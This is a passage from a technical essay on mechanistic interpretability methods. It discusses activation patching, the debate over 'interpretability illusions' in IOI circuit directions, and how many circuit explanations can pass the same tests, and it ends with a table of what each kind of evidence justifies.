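Whether transfer is necessary therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is that a head's output causes the rest of the model to add, inserting that output into other prompts should help produce addition there, at least where no other instruction competes with it. If the claim is that the head performs the same operation in two tasks, it makes more sense to test the head separately in each task, with swaps suited to that task. Merullo and colleagues' repair of the Colored Objects circuit is closer to this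 second kind of test.

If a node's role never has to hold outside its original context, a researcher could explain away any failure elsewhere by saying that the role doesn't apply there. Researchers can prevent this by stating in advance which prompts the role should cover and testing it on new prompts of that kind.

### Patches that use a dormant pathway

A successful swap can also give the wrong idea of where the model keeps its information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

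$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3$$

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is zero on every input. For the input 1, $h = (1, 0, 1)$. Patching from the input 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the sum of the first two units from 1 to 5, with the increase split equally, so $h$ becomes $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the input 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. The patch produces this output by using the first unit's variation between the two inputs to activate the second unit.

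MLP blocks have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, a block has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to the 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the position of the repeated name in IOI. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found important, and the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference and how often it changed the model's answer to the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

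| What they patched | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers changed | Stream: reduction | Stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP has a large effect on the logits, but patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when its disconnected part is removed. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks.

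In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and call such cases facts about distributed representations. They argue that removing the disconnected part can make even a correct direction fail. They apply this check to the third unit of the toy network and find that patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

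That calculation depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues define the check as a patch along the line that this part spans, which requires rescaling it to length one. The rescaled direction is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it changes $h$ to $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, so the output is $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$. The correct direction therefore passes, and the misleading one also passes because removing its disconnected part leaves the same line. The check can't distinguish the two directions in this network, whichever side is right about the general case.

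Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. They point out that finding a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers would count as a failed search by the usual standard, so no one should have assigned that direction a role. They also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction could match an algorithm that returns the other prompt's answer, and it might not work on any new fact.

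Makelov and colleagues anticipate the objection about accuracy by pointing out that several nodes often share a job. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. When they searched each head in layer 8 separately for the position signal, accuracy was 0% every time, even for heads 8.6 and 8.10, which are S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit. But when they searched all the layer's heads together, leaving out either of these two reduced accuracy the most. A strict test on single heads would have missed a role that is well supported when the heads are tested together.

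The two groups agree that the layer 8 MLP carries little information about position. Comparing a learned direction with the whole node is a useful safeguard, whatever the problem is called. The problem is less of a concern when researchers assign a role to a whole head and swap its entire output, because the swap can't separate parts of the output that normally cancel out.

### Many explanations can pass the same tests

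Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations of their small XOR network passed the usual tests. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations. Starting from two algorithms for XOR, they also found 159 ways to match an algorithm's variables to neurons with 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

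One neuron can have two labels. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are true. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.3 count as "true", and an AND gate if only those above 0.7 do. Either label can pass if the labels of later neurons are consistent with it.

In this invented case, the labels conflict partly because the analysis allows only two values. "Counts the true inputs" would describe the neuron better than either gate does. Some of the 45,543 explanations may be incomplete in the same way, so the total probably overstates how much serious disagreement is possible. But this incompleteness doesn't account for the different circuits.

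As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits that could explain a network rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the effect levelled off after four gates. Language models learn far more tasks than that, which may rule out some explanations, but no one can list all the candidates in a model of that size to check.

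Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the model. This is reasonable when the aim is to change one behaviour. It is less satisfactory for role labels, because comparing labels across tasks or models assumes that they describe the nodes and not the analyst's choice among equally good explanations. Researchers can at least name the most plausible alternative explanations and choose inputs for which the explanations predict different outputs, as with the swap from (2, 4, 7).

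### The strongest claim each kind of evidence supports

The table lists what a positive result from each kind of test would justify, assuming suitable controls.

| Evidence | Strongest role claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Attention pattern | The head attends to this kind of token on the tested texts |
| Weights | The node would write this if it received the specified input |
| Decodability | The node's activation contains information about the task |
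| Necessity | The model relies on the node for this task under this type of ablation |
| Same-prompt repair | The model needs the node's contribution at these positions |
| Interchange interventions within a task | The node acts as this variable on the tested inputs, if the plausible alternatives predicted different outputs |
| Cross-prompt transfer that exceeds its controls | The node carries this value or operation in a form that the model can use in the other prompts tested |
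| Interchange interventions repeated in several tasks | The node has the same role in those tasks, so a shared role label is justified |
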